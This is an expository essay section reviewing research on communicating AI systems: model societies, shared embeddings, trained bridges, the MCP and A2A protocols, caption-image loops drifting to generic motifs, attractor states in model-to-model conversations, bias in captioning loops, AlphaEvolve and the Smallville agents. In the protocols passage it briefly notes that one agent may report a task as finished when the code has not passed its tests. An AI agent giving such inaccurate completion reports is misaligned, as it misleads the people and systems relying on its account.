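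Describing an image in words works badly when the relevant detail is spread over the whole image or hard to name. This affects tasks such as redrawing a picture faithfully, matching a shade of paint, deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger, and noticing a faint mark on an X-ray that nobody asked about. A longer description helps with some of these, but only to a point, because people have no words for most differences between two faces. Passing images and captions back and forth repeatedly loses more detail.

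### Societies that ask questions

When one system describes something to another without knowing which details matter, it can do better if the other system asks it questions. In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) built groups of models that question one another in text, and called them societies after Minsky's theory. They tested the groups on seven kinds of task: answering questions about pictures, captioning, improving prompts for an image generator, making 3D models, finding a moment in first-person video, exploring simulated houses, and open-ended writing and programming.

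The most informative experiment used about 1,100 multiple-choice questions that combine a picture with general knowledge, such as the century in which the object shown was invented. Two copies of an OpenAI language model worked with three smaller models that can answer questions about images. One copy, the organiser, sent the vision models a simpler question and used their answers to write the next. In one example, it first identified the object in the picture as a jet aeroplane, then sent a question about the year of the first powered, controlled flight. One vision model returned "1903" and another "By the first mate", which the organiser left out of its summary. The other copy, the leader, used that summary to choose the final answer.

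| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26.7% |
| Language model without the picture | 43.8% |
| BLIP-2, one of the vision models, alone | 44.8% |
| Language model with a caption | 54.5% |
| Society with three vision models, one round | 55.8% |
| Society with one vision model, ten rounds | 59.5% or 62.1% |
| Society with three vision models, ten rounds | 67.4% |

The range in the second-to-last row depends on which vision model took part. All of these societies scored higher than either kind of part alone, and the best also beat GPV-2, which was trained on the task and scored 60.3 percent. A single round hardly improved on a caption, though, and most of the gain came from asking more questions. This fits the caption calculation, since a question can direct the describer to the few bits that the answer needs. But the extra questions also meant that the best society used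 far more computation than the systems it beat, so the result doesn't meet the equal-budget standard. The 67.4 percent also comes from the validation set, which researchers normally use for tuning. Zhuge and colleagues found that the wording of the prompts strongly affected performance, and if they adjusted the wording on the same questions, the score may be too high.

Zhuge and colleagues also compared a central structure, in which only the leader decides, with a voting structure, in which the vision models could read one another's replies, change their own and vote on the final answer. After five rounds the central structure scored 66.2 percent and the voting structure 63.4 percent, a difference of about 30 questions out of 1,100. The researchers suspected that the vision models understood language too poorly to be good voters.

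Voting did better on the video task. Four copies of ChatGPT each received part of a written narration of the video and discussed where the requested moment was. Their majority vote beat the decision of a fifth copy acting as editor, while a single agent did no better than random guessing. All the voters were capable language models, which is consistent with the suspicion about the vision models, but the two tasks differ in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

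The evidence was weakest for the largest society, which had 129 members. It consisted of 26 "artists", each made of three copies of ChatGPT, along with 50 "critics" and one vote collector, and its winning prompt went to the image generator DALL-E 2. The artists had instructions to follow different styles, such as cubism, and the critics had different professions, such as lawyer. All 129 members were the same language model with different instructions, so adding members did not widen the range of skills as premise 1 requires. Zhuge and colleagues looked at examples and judged the pictures to be generally more artistic, but they acknowledged the need for systematic measurement.

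Fluent text can hide a loss of accuracy. For a press photograph of a volcano in Iceland, the initial caption was "a volcano is a volcano that is a volcano". After the exchange, the caption described a striking eruption in Hawaii, with lava streams in the distance. On 310 such photographs, the society scored 20.6 against 11.3 for BLIP-2, but the score measured similarity to the names in the accompanying article's first paragraph, not whether the caption was true. In the 3D task, more than two rounds brought no significant improvement, and the house-exploring robot was compared mainly with random movement. In the later journal version, Zhuge and colleagues present the work as a proposal supported by demonstrations, which fairly describes most of it.

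### Shared vector spaces

Systems can also exchange vectors directly, which avoids naming everything. This only works if their vectors are compatible. Two models trained separately may both represent a dog with a list of 1,000 numbers, but the two lists will normally be unrelated.

CLIP solves this for images and text by training an encoder for each, so that matching pictures and captions end up with similar vectors. An encoder is a network that turns an input into vectors. ImageBind, which Meta introduced in 2023, extended the approach to six kinds of data: images, text, sound, depth, heat images and readings from motion sensors. Collecting examples of every possible pair would have been impractical, so its developers used images as the common partner. For an image vector q and the vector k of a matching sound, training lowers the loss

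L = −log [ exp(q·k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/τ) ]

where q·k measures how similar the two vectors are, the sum runs over the matching sound and a batch of non-matching ones, and τ controls how sharply training separates them. The loss is small when the correct sound is much closer to the image than the others are. Because text and sounds both end up near matching images, they also end up near each other, even though nobody trained ImageBind on pairs of text and sound. Its developers could then feed the vector for a sound into an image generator built for CLIP's vectors and get a picture of what made the sound, without any words.

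A single vector for a whole image leaves out a great deal. Training an encoder to match images with captions also does little to preserve details that captions rarely mention. A shared space therefore works well for finding related things, but less well for identifying exactly what is in an image and where.

Ben-David, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *APOLLO*, used vectors differently, letting several models influence each word as GPT-2 writes it. Suppose the task is a romantic caption for a photograph. GPT-2 proposes candidates for the next word, and CLIP rates the 512 likeliest by how well the sentence so far would fit the picture. A style classifier rates them by how romantic they make it. The program multiplies the two ratings. A word with ratings of 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.08, while one with two ratings of 0.4 gets 0.16, so the product favours words that satisfy both models. The program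 then adjusts GPT-2's cache, the internal vectors it keeps for the preceding words, to reduce

L = CE(p, p₀) + λ · CE(p, p_CLIP × p_style)

Here p is GPT-2's current set of probabilities for the next word, p₀ is its original set, and CE, the cross-entropy, measures how poorly two sets of probabilities match. The first term keeps the sentence close to what GPT-2 would normally write, and λ sets how strongly the other models can change it. GPT-2's parameters don't change. In another version, the style classifier first adjusts CLIP's vectors, so the two guides influence each other before either influences GPT-2.

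That version reached 37 percent accuracy on romantic style, compared with 14 percent for the best variant of ZeroCap. Its captions were less fluent and matched the images less well (0.280 against 0.317). The same pattern held for humorous captions. The tests also favoured the method, because the models used to score the captions, CLIP for image match and the classifier for style, had also guided the writing of them. The gain in style is therefore less certain than it looks. The method still shows that frozen models can influence one another without exchanging sentences. It requires access to a model's internal vectors, so Ben-David and colleagues used GPT-2 instead of the more capable GPT-3, whose internals OpenAI didn't release.

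### Trained bridges between frozen models

If two models use incompatible vectors, a designer can train a small network to translate between them. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) joined a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model with 70 billion parameters. A new component condensed each image into 64 vectors, and new layers inside the language model used them as it generated text. Each new layer had a gate that started at zero, so at the start of training the language model behaved exactly as it had before, and the images gradually began to influence its output.

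BLIP-2, which Salesforce released in 2023, used a much smaller bridge of 188 million parameters. Salesforce first trained the bridge with the image encoder, to extract visual information related to text, and then with the language model, to put that information into a form the language model could use. The bridge passes the language model 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 393,000 bits at 16 bits per number. That is more than 470 times the limit for the caption. In Salesforce's tests, BLIP-2 beat Flamingo by 8.7 percentage points on a set of questions about images that neither had trained on, although Flamingo had 54 times as many trained parameters.

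The bit count is an upper limit, and much of that capacity may go unused. More importantly, vectors can record that an object is slightly to the left of another, that a colour lies between two named shades, or that an animal is probably a dog but could be a wolf. A caption has to reduce each of these to a few words or leave it out. People can't read the vectors, though, so it is harder to find out what went wrong between the systems. Replacing either model also usually means training a new bridge.

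Some systems that look like bridges involve much more training. *Language Models are General-Purpose Interfaces* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes MetaLM, in which encoders for different kinds of input connect to a single language model through a simple layer that converts their vectors to the right size. In the text-only version, the encoder handled randomly chosen passages of 64 to 128 tokens, making up a quarter of each training text, and the language model learned to predict the rest. Hao and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter language model from scratch and updated the last two layers of the encoder. The language model therefore learned to use the encoder's vectors from the start, which is different from joining two finished systems.

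This distinction matters for premise 2. Bridges carry much more information than captions, but training one requires suitable examples and access to the internals of both models. Most companies that sell access to their most capable models keep the internals private, so systems from rival companies communicate mainly through text and files.

### Message protocols

A message protocol is a set of rules for the format and order of messages. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect language models to tools and data. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connection for every combination of application and tool. Under MCP, a program that offers tools sends the application running the model a list of each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs. The application adds this list to the model's context. If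 the model writes a request to use a tool, the application sends the request to the program in a standard format and passes the result back to the model.

Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let whole agents communicate with each other. Each agent publishes a "card" listing its skills and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a task, which may take minutes or days, and the receiving agent reports whether it is working, needs more information or has finished. Messages can contain text, files and structured data. The agents don't have to reveal their memory, tools or internal reasoning, so companies can cooperate without exposing how their systems work.

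The two protocols do different jobs, and a single system can use both. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025, although a competitor, Anthropic, had created it. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects. Anthropic placed MCP with a new foundation under the same non-profit that December. Rivals could then build on both protocols more easily, because neither still belonged to the company that had created it.

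Protocols make systems easier to connect, but they don't increase how much information a caption can hold. MCP can deliver an image file, for example, but a language model that accepts only text still needs a description of it. A standard format also can't ensure that a message is accurate or that two agents interpret it the same way. One agent may report a task as finished because it has written some code, while the agent that requested the code takes "finished" to mean that the code has passed its tests.

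### Why joint training displaced many pipelines

Voice assistants built from separate models lose information when those models exchange only text. In ChatGPT's original voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The transcript dropped the speaker's tone, background sounds and any sign that several people were talking, and the reply couldn't include laughter or singing. According to OpenAI, the average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and sound, with an average delay of about a third of a second.

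A more general advantage of joint training is that corrections for a wrong answer reach every part of the system, including the part that processes the image. If answers often depend on the positions of objects, the visual part learns to preserve positions. In a pipeline of frozen models, a wrong answer doesn't change the describer, so it will leave out the same detail next time. Many current models still have a separate image encoder, but in practice they differ from frozen models joined by a bridge because training also changes the models on either side.

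Joint training may even affect how a model handles text on its own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, averaged a model's internal vectors for text and for images, and took the difference between the averages as a direction v, scaled to length 1. During tasks that involved no images, they then removed this direction from each internal vector h:

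h ← h − α(h·v)v

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along v. In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that represents words and pieces of images as tokens in one vocabulary, removing this component lowered accuracy at following a route described in words by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy at evaluating logical expressions by 5.6 points. Removing random directions never had a comparable effect. In LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching design, removing the same direction lowered accuracy on the route task by only 2 points.

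Text-only versions of another model family, Qwen, already depended on such a direction to some extent, and training on images strengthened that dependence. Zhang and colleagues use "emergent" for a dependence that appears or grows with joint training, yet another meaning of the word. Their experiment shows that the models rely on something connected with images when they reason about space, but not that training on images made them better at it. Even so, frozen models that exchange captions can't change in this way.

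Joint training also has drawbacks. Zeng and colleagues pointed out that adapting a language model with more than 100 billion parameters is expensive, can make it less robust on unfamiliar data and leaves it with knowledge that goes out of date. Their video system shows that connecting existing models can be sensible when a task has little training data.

### Where specialists remain useful

Specialised systems such as search engines, calculators and chess engines are still used where a task needs an exact result, current information or a large amount of routine processing. *Interfaze* (Khurdula, Agarwal and Khemlani, 2026) describes a commercial system in which small models read scanned pages, locate objects, extract numbers from charts and transcribe recordings. Other components search the web, look up documentation and run code. A controller decides which components a request needs, and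 a large language model writes the answer.

The large model receives a compact record instead of the original pixels or sound. The record has four kinds of entry: short statements, the items they concern, the relations between those items, and the source of each piece of information. An item can include coordinates on the page, and a relation can link a line on a chart to its label. A transcript records who spoke and when. The record is still text, but it can hold details that an ordinary caption would omit, and a person can check an answer against its source. Each kind of entry has a fixed length limit, so another component has to select what is relevant and discard the rest.

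JigsawStack, the company behind Interfaze, reports that the system scores 90.9 percent on a test of questions about charts and 91.4 percent on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. The chart result is more relevant because MMLU's questions are written, so the score depends much more on the large language model than on the specialists that read images and sound. Khurdula and colleagues argue that their design moves most of the computation to cheaper models, and they name delays and collecting unnecessary context as its main weaknesses. Saving money on documents and recordings is a good reason to use specialists, but it is a more modest goal than general intelligence.

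Interfaze also shows how far premise 1 depends on the designers' foresight. The system can handle a wide range of requests because its designers anticipated many kinds of input and built a component for each, and because a general-purpose language model performs the last step of every request. If a user asked whether a speaker sounded frightened, the transcript's words, times and speaker labels would be little help. The designers would have to add another specialist and a new kind of entry in the record before the system could answer reliably.

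## What happens when systems run on from a seed prompt

Premise 3 is that connected systems left to interact from a seed prompt will keep producing useful new work. This could be true even though detail is lost between pictures and captions, because the systems could replace what they lose with something better. A misread drawing might give the planner of the frozen harbour an idea that wasn't in the prompt. Whether the premise holds depends on where the replacements come from and whether they build on one another over many rounds.

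### A hundred rounds of pictures and captions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, in a closed loop. The generator drew a scene from a text, and LLaVA described the drawing in 50 words or fewer. That description became the generator's next prompt, and the loop ran for 100 rounds. Neither model received anything else from earlier rounds.

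Runs that start from similar scenes might end similarly for that reason alone, so the researchers looked for seed prompts that were as different from each other as possible. A language model wrote one-sentence scenes of at most 30 words, using random words as inspiration. A program kept a pool of 100 sentences. At each of 2,000 steps, it produced a variation on one of them and kept the variation if it was more unusual than the least unusual sentence in the pool. In one of the resulting seeds, somebody sitting alone in nature finds an old book of exactly eight pages in a forgotten language.

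To compare texts, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between two embeddings u and v is

distance = 1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with little in common have a distance near 1. The researchers also varied LLaVA's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. They ran all 100 seeds at each of seven temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs.

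In every condition, the descriptions' distance from the seed rose quickly and then levelled off, at about 0.85 at low temperatures and 0.87 at high ones. The seeds were about 0.90 apart, so a run ended almost as far from its own seed as the seeds were from one another. After this distance levelled off, the descriptions kept changing but moved little further from the seed. The distance between consecutive descriptions settled after about 20 rounds, at roughly 0.13 for the lowest temperatures and 0.22 for the highest.

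One run started from a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to persuade the public to accept a fragile peace deal. The first image showed a man in a suit against newsprint. By the 34th, the scene was a classical library, and by the 100th, it was a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and no trace of politics. Hintze and his co-authors sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night and sports scenes. They call the result "visual elevator music" and describe the common themes as attractors, which are states, or small sets of states, that a repeated process tends towards from many different starting points.

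### How strong the evidence is

The drift away from the seeds is well supported, but the number 12 is not. The researchers used k-means, a method that divides any data into as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the data contain natural groups. They chose the number beyond which adding groups stopped helping much. This gave 14 to 20 groups for single temperatures but only 12 for all 700 runs together. Hintze and colleagues take the lower number as a sign that loops at different temperatures end in the same places. That would explain why the number didn't rise when they pooled the runs, but not why it fell, since the pooled runs include every group found at any single temperature.

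Some of the groups are also very broad, such as one that combines landscapes with animals. A better test of convergence would compare the average distance between final descriptions with the average distance between seeds, but the article's main text gives only the figure for the seeds. The pictures are more persuasive than the clustering, because a lonely tree and a room with three tall windows appear repeatedly among the 100 final images at one temperature.

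The instructions may have contributed to the result. LLaVA had to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms", which probably favoured dramatic light and grand rooms over, say, a man reading a memo. An instruction to list the objects and their positions might have led to different images.

To find out whether the drift depended on the two models, the researchers combined four image generators with four describers and ran each of the 16 pairs from 40 seeds. All the pairs ended in groups of similar images, with slight differences between pairs. The choice of describer accounted for about 13.6 percent of the variance in how far the text moved from one round to the next. The choice of generator accounted for 0.2 percent, and the specific pairing for another 0.8 percent. About 85 percent of the variance remains unexplained, so these figures don't establish that the describer controls the loop.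 The measure also favours the describer, because it compares texts that the describer writes. It covers only the size of the steps, so it can't be used to work out which model determines where a run ends.

Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA both date from 2023, and the LLaVA version in the main experiment had only 13 billion parameters. A stronger model that could write longer descriptions might preserve much more of a scene. The researchers tried a generator that accepts up to 512 tokens, but embedding distances between long texts aren't comparable with distances between short ones, so they could not tell whether longer descriptions preserved more.

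They also let some runs continue for 1,000 rounds but did not analyse these systematically. Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* that the images in these longer runs became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to a different generic theme several hundred rounds later. A loop may therefore stay on one theme for a long time without settling on it permanently.

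People passing messages along a chain produce similar drift. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which each person learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the first person saw, the chains tended towards a rising straight line, which people find easy to learn. Drift like that in the image loops therefore seems to come from repeated copying by copiers with the same expectations, whether they are people or machines.

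### Why a loop loses its starting point

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state. The caption loop fits this description, because the generator receives only the latest caption and the describer only the latest image. Suppose, as an invented example, that an unusual scene has a 0.7 chance of surviving each round. Otherwise it turns into something generic, and the loop never returns to it. The share of runs that still show the scene after n rounds is

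0.7ⁿ

The seed's chance of surviving falls to 2.8 percent after 10 rounds and 0.08 percent after 20. Any seed with the same chance of surviving each round would disappear equally fast, whether it was about a prime minister or a book in a forgotten language.

It is more realistic to let the loop occasionally come back to an unusual scene. Let f be the chance of losing it in a round, r the chance of returning to it, and s the share of runs that start with it. After n rounds the share is

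r/(r + f) + [s − r/(r + f)] · (1 − f − r)ⁿ

Only the second term contains s, so only that term varies with the seed, and it shrinks each round. With f = 0.3 and r = 0.01, the shares are as follows.

| Rounds | Started unusual, no return | Started unusual, 1% return | Started generic, 1% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 1% |
| 5 | 17% | 18% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
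| 20 | 0.08% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

In the last two columns, starting the run with something unusual makes almost no difference after 20 rounds. The long-run mixture depends on f and r, which are properties of the models and the instructions. If training has made an image generator much more likely to draw a lighthouse than a prime minister, the mixture will contain many lighthouses.

Generic themes can also replace one another, but much more slowly. If a lighthouse theme has a 0.002 chance of changing in each round, it lasts 500 rounds on average. It would change within 100 rounds in about 18 percent of runs, and within 1,000 rounds in about 86 percent. A researcher who stopped at 100 rounds would mostly see stability, and would have to continue for longer to see sudden switches of the kind Milton describes.

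Some loops stay dependent on their starting point. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, distinguish ergodic loops, which settle into the same long-run distribution from any start, from loops that do not. They repeatedly applied CycleGAN, a pair of networks that turn horses in photographs into zebras and back. These networks add little or no randomness, and different starting images ended in different regions. A loop can get stuck near its starting point unless it has enough randomness to move away.

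In another of their experiments, a frozen image generator received only numerical features of its own previous images. Handwritten digits stayed recognisable for many rounds, though they gradually lost fine detail. With more varied photographs, the images kept rough signs of their category, but the objects in them merged. This fits the caption calculation, since a small message can hold most of the important information in a handwritten 7 but not in a street scene.

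A loop that has lost its seed could still do useful work, since it could in principle settle into a distribution full of good ideas. But a memoryless loop can't build on an idea for long, because each improvement is another unusual state that the next round may erase.

### Two language models with nothing to do

When two language models converse, each usually receives the whole transcript, including the seed prompt, until the conversation outgrows the context window. This gives them an advantage over a caption loop. If the caption loops drifted only because they lost information, conversations should drift much less.

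The best-known case suggests that conversations between AI systems can narrow rather than develop. In May 2025 Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between copies of its model Claude. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the finding that, in more than 90 percent of conversations, the two copies moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary. A transcript in the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with little more than "Namaste", folded-hands emoji and stage directions for silence.

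Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that each copy reflects the other's positive tendencies slightly more strongly. If every reply were 10 percent warmer than the last, the warmth would grow about 17-fold over 30 replies. On this account, the systems drift even though the transcript preserves the seed, because the transcript also fills up with their own habits and each new reply continues the most recent pattern. A memory that contains only what the systems have written can strengthen the drift.

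*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested whether other models do the same. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and a prompt that gave them freedom to explore but no task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Some models from other companies therefore reach this state, and not all of Anthropic's do.

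The classification could exaggerate how alike these conversations were. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into six phases taken from earlier work on the same attractor, so every conversation was placed somewhere in a progression towards bliss. An open-ended invitation to explore may also encourage models to reflect on themselves. However, a separate analysis of the messages' embeddings found that conversations by the same model tended to end in the same region of the embedding space, including those that never reached bliss.

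The conversations had one arguably useful effect. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed a finished conversation before a set of hazardous requests, all five models that had room to improve gave safe answers more often. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the effect. Nobody had asked the models to become safer, and they would not have detected the change.

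Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each pair was either two copies of one model or two different models. They subtracted the average embedding for each topic to separate a conversation's style from its subject. Copies of the same model still tended to end in a region characteristic of that model. The researchers' score for how well these regions are separated is weak evidence, because it would exceed their threshold of 1 even if two models' endpoints had the same distribution. The stronger evidence is that repeated runs returned to similar regions, and that models with no side to defend showed the same pattern. Having a topic kept the models on that subject, but each model's tendencies still shaped how the conversation developed.

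Pairing different models changed where they ended. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67 on average, and Claude Haiku least, at 0.27. The measure would show some movement even without any influence, because two runs of the same model never end in exactly the same place. The models' behaviour is clearer evidence of influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than when talking to copies of themselves. Mixing models can therefore spread a habit from one to the other without producing a new idea.

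In the neutral discussions each model settled at its own level of support for the topic, and in mixed debates some softened their positions while Grok kept its position, so the models didn't simply become more extreme. Their behaviour was fairly predictable from which models were involved. That helps with monitoring such a system, but it is disappointing for anyone who hopes the system will keep discovering things.

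### Who disappears from the pictures

In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) studied how an image generator fills in what captions leave out about people. They started with photographs from PHASE, which shows people in everyday scenes, and RAF-DB, which shows mostly faces. A version of LLaVA described the person's activity or emotion, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a new picture from the description. Most descriptions used neutral words such as "person", and few mentioned age or ethnicity.

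| Pictures | Share of people labelled | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | female | 59% | 92% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | aged 40 or over | 25% | 8% |
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | Asian | 16% | 0.7% |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | female | 23% | 66% |
| Sports (PHASE) | female | 9% | 20% |

The changes don't all follow familiar stereotypes. Women became more common in sports pictures, although people often associate sport with men. Black faces became more common among happy and angry people, and white faces among surprised and disgusted people. The most consistent change was towards younger people.

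Dogan and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often than chance the original and new pictures received the same label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For happy faces in RAF-DB, kappa was 0.09 for gender, 0.02 for age and −0.02 for ethnicity. A single round erased nearly all information about the person's gender, age and ethnicity, and the new picture mainly reflected the generator's defaults. Kappa for gender was higher in sports scenes, at 0.26, perhaps because clothing and setting gave the generator some clues.

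These figures probably include some measurement error. The original photographs came with labels from the collections, while another LLaVA model labelled the generated ones, and the two methods may give different labels for the same face. The large experiments used only one round per photograph, because further rounds had changed little in smaller tests. They are therefore good evidence that captions can remove information about people, but weak evidence that bias keeps growing as a loop continues. The researchers suggest that the models rely on irrelevant parts of an image, such as hair or background, but this is hard to confirm because the describer's attention was, on average, spread almost evenly over the regions they compared.

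The describer's instructions asked only about the emotion or activity, though a short caption could also have included a person's age and gender. The loop didn't reliably preserve even the emotion or activity. After one round, the classifier recognised 53 percent of the happy RAF-DB faces as happy, down from 84 percent. Recognition of sports scenes rose from 70 to 82 percent, presumably because the generator drew more typical examples of sport.

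### What keeps a loop productive

A designer can stop the drift by comparing each new version with the original. *Learning How to Ask* (Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CyclePrompt. To write a program, GPT-4 turns a task description into code and then back into a description. It compares the new description with the original and writes a hint about the differences, which becomes part of the next prompt. After four cycles, GPT-4 solved 87.2 percent of the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval test, compared with 80.5 percent without the method, a gain of 11 problems.

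The gain was much smaller for captions. The system drew a picture from its own caption, compared it with the original photograph and revised the caption. Using only the revised caption, another model could answer 65.2 percent of questions about the photograph, compared with 63.2 percent using a caption written in one attempt and 82 percent using the photograph itself. Diesendruck and colleagues think code works better because a precise change in the description produces a precise change in the program, while an image generator responds less exactly.

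They also show that such a loop can drift while still meeting its goal. Starting from the words "a happy day", it moved from a wedding photograph to a generic walk in a garden. Every image fitted the words, so the comparison found nothing to correct. When the loop started from a picture, which rules out far more alternatives, it stayed close to the original for 20 cycles. *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) uses a similar method: the describer keeps the original picture and sends only corrections until it judges the copy close enough. This kind of comparison prevents loss, but at best it produces a faithful copy.

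New information can also come from outside, whether from people, instruments or a world that many agents share. This matters even more if the models can learn. Gao and Li (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, analysed a text model and an image model that retrain on each other's output. They reduced the text model to a list of K texts with probabilities p₁ to p_K and measured its diversity as

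H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

H is 0 if the model always produces the same text and highest if all texts are equally likely. If a text has a probability of 1 percent and each round of training uses 100 samples, there is a 37 percent chance that the text doesn't appear in a given round. If it doesn't appear and each image clearly identifies its text, the retrained model gives the missing text a probability of zero, and it can never return. Gao and Li prove that diversity tends to disappear even when only one of the models learns, and that it disappears faster when both do. Adding texts or images from outside prevents the collapse. Their models are far simpler than real ones, but the result suggests that learning alone may not preserve diversity in a closed loop.

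To improve on its starting point, a loop needs some way to recognise improvements and keep them. The two-state chain shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a useful idea has a 1 percent chance of arising in each round and, as before, a 30 percent chance of being lost in the next. In the long run the loop will have the idea only 3.2 percent of the time. If a scorer recognises it and never lets the system discard it, the chance of having it after n rounds is

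1 − 0.99ⁿ

If the models have a 1 percent chance of producing an idea in each round, and a scorer keeps it once it appears, the chance that the system has the idea is 63 percent after 100 rounds and 99 percent after about 460. The models don't become more inventive over these rounds. The scorer also has to be reliable, because if it mistakenly discards the idea in 1 percent of rounds, the long-run chance that the system has the idea falls to 50 percent.

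Hintze and colleagues themselves used a scorer to prepare their seeds, although they don't present this as a comparison with the image loops. The program that selected unusual sentences worked with a frozen language model for 2,000 steps, far longer than the 100 rounds of the main experiment. The sentences became more varied, with the average distance from a sentence to its ten nearest neighbours rising from 0.63 to 0.75. However, the scorer rewarded only difference, so the seeds didn't necessarily get better.

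Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, applies selection to useful work. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores every candidate. AlphaEvolve puts successful earlier programs into a prompt for Gemini language models, which generate changes. It then runs the changed programs and stores the good ones in a database. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

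Premise 3 does not hold for AlphaEvolve, because people choose the problem and write the scorer, and running each program provides information that wasn't in the models' messages. The models need no further training because the database stores the improvements. AlphaEvolve is good evidence that language models can produce new and useful work over many rounds, but not that they will do so from a seed prompt alone.

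Selection of this kind works only where a program can distinguish better answers from worse ones. This is possible in much of mathematics and computing, but nobody can write a reliable scorer for a town's history or its songs. A designer could ask another language model to judge them, as CyclePrompt does with its comparisons, but the loop would then tend towards whatever that model rates highly, which might be another stock scene like the stormy lighthouse.

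## What groups of agents do when left together

The loops described so far mostly had two participants, with little to respond to except each other's messages. Researchers have also placed many language-model agents in a shared world, where each agent encounters different events and neighbours and so builds its own history. These groups develop patterns that nobody scripted. For premise 4, it matters whether a pattern is a new ability or only a new social arrangement, such as a custom or a hierarchy.

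### A town of 25 agents

The best-known early example is Smallville, a simulated town with houses, a café, a park and a college. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to produce the behaviour of its 25 inhabitants. Each agent had a written record of everything it observed, from a conversation to an empty refrigerator. The full record was too long for the model's context window, so a program scored the entries and put only the highest-ranked ones into the prompt:

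score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scaled each term from 0 to 1. Recency fell by 0.5 percent for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the entry. The language model rated each event's importance from 1 to 10, giving 2 to tidying a room and 8 to asking a crush out. Relevance measured how close the entry's embedding was to that of the current situation.

Two or three times a day, the model also drew general conclusions from the latest 100 entries and added them to the record. For example, it concluded that a student called Klaus was dedicated to his research. The model kept the agents consistent by planning each day in five to eight blocks, then dividing these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, it would have sent Klaus to lunch at 12:00, and again at 12:30 and 1:00.

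At the start, only Sam's record mentioned that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella's mentioned a Valentine's Day party at the café. Two game days later, eight agents knew about the candidacy and 13 about the party, and the researchers traced each case to a conversation in the agent's record. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300. Isabella's invitation reached 12 agents, and five of them came to the party. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four expressed interest but never added it to their plans.

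The researchers had supplied much of this story. They gave each character a paragraph about its job, personality and relationships. Isabella started out intending to hold a party at a set date, time and place, and Maria's description said she had a crush on Klaus, whom she then invited. The agents added the invitations, the decorations and the decisions about whether to come. A single agent with the same instructions would probably have done most of that, although nobody could have predicted which neighbours would hear the news. The language model also influenced the agents' manners. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for the party, even a Shakespeare reading that didn't suit her character, and later said she was very interested in literature.

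To evaluate the agents, Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank interview answers by believability. Agents with the full design beat versions that lacked some of the memory or planning, and also beat answers that crowdworkers had written in character. This is evidence that memory makes an agent more convincing, but we can learn little from it about what the town could do as a group. The experiment used one model for two game days, so we don't know whether another model would have produced the same events. The town spread news less well than a notice sent to everyone would have, since the conversations about the party reached only about half the inhabitants.

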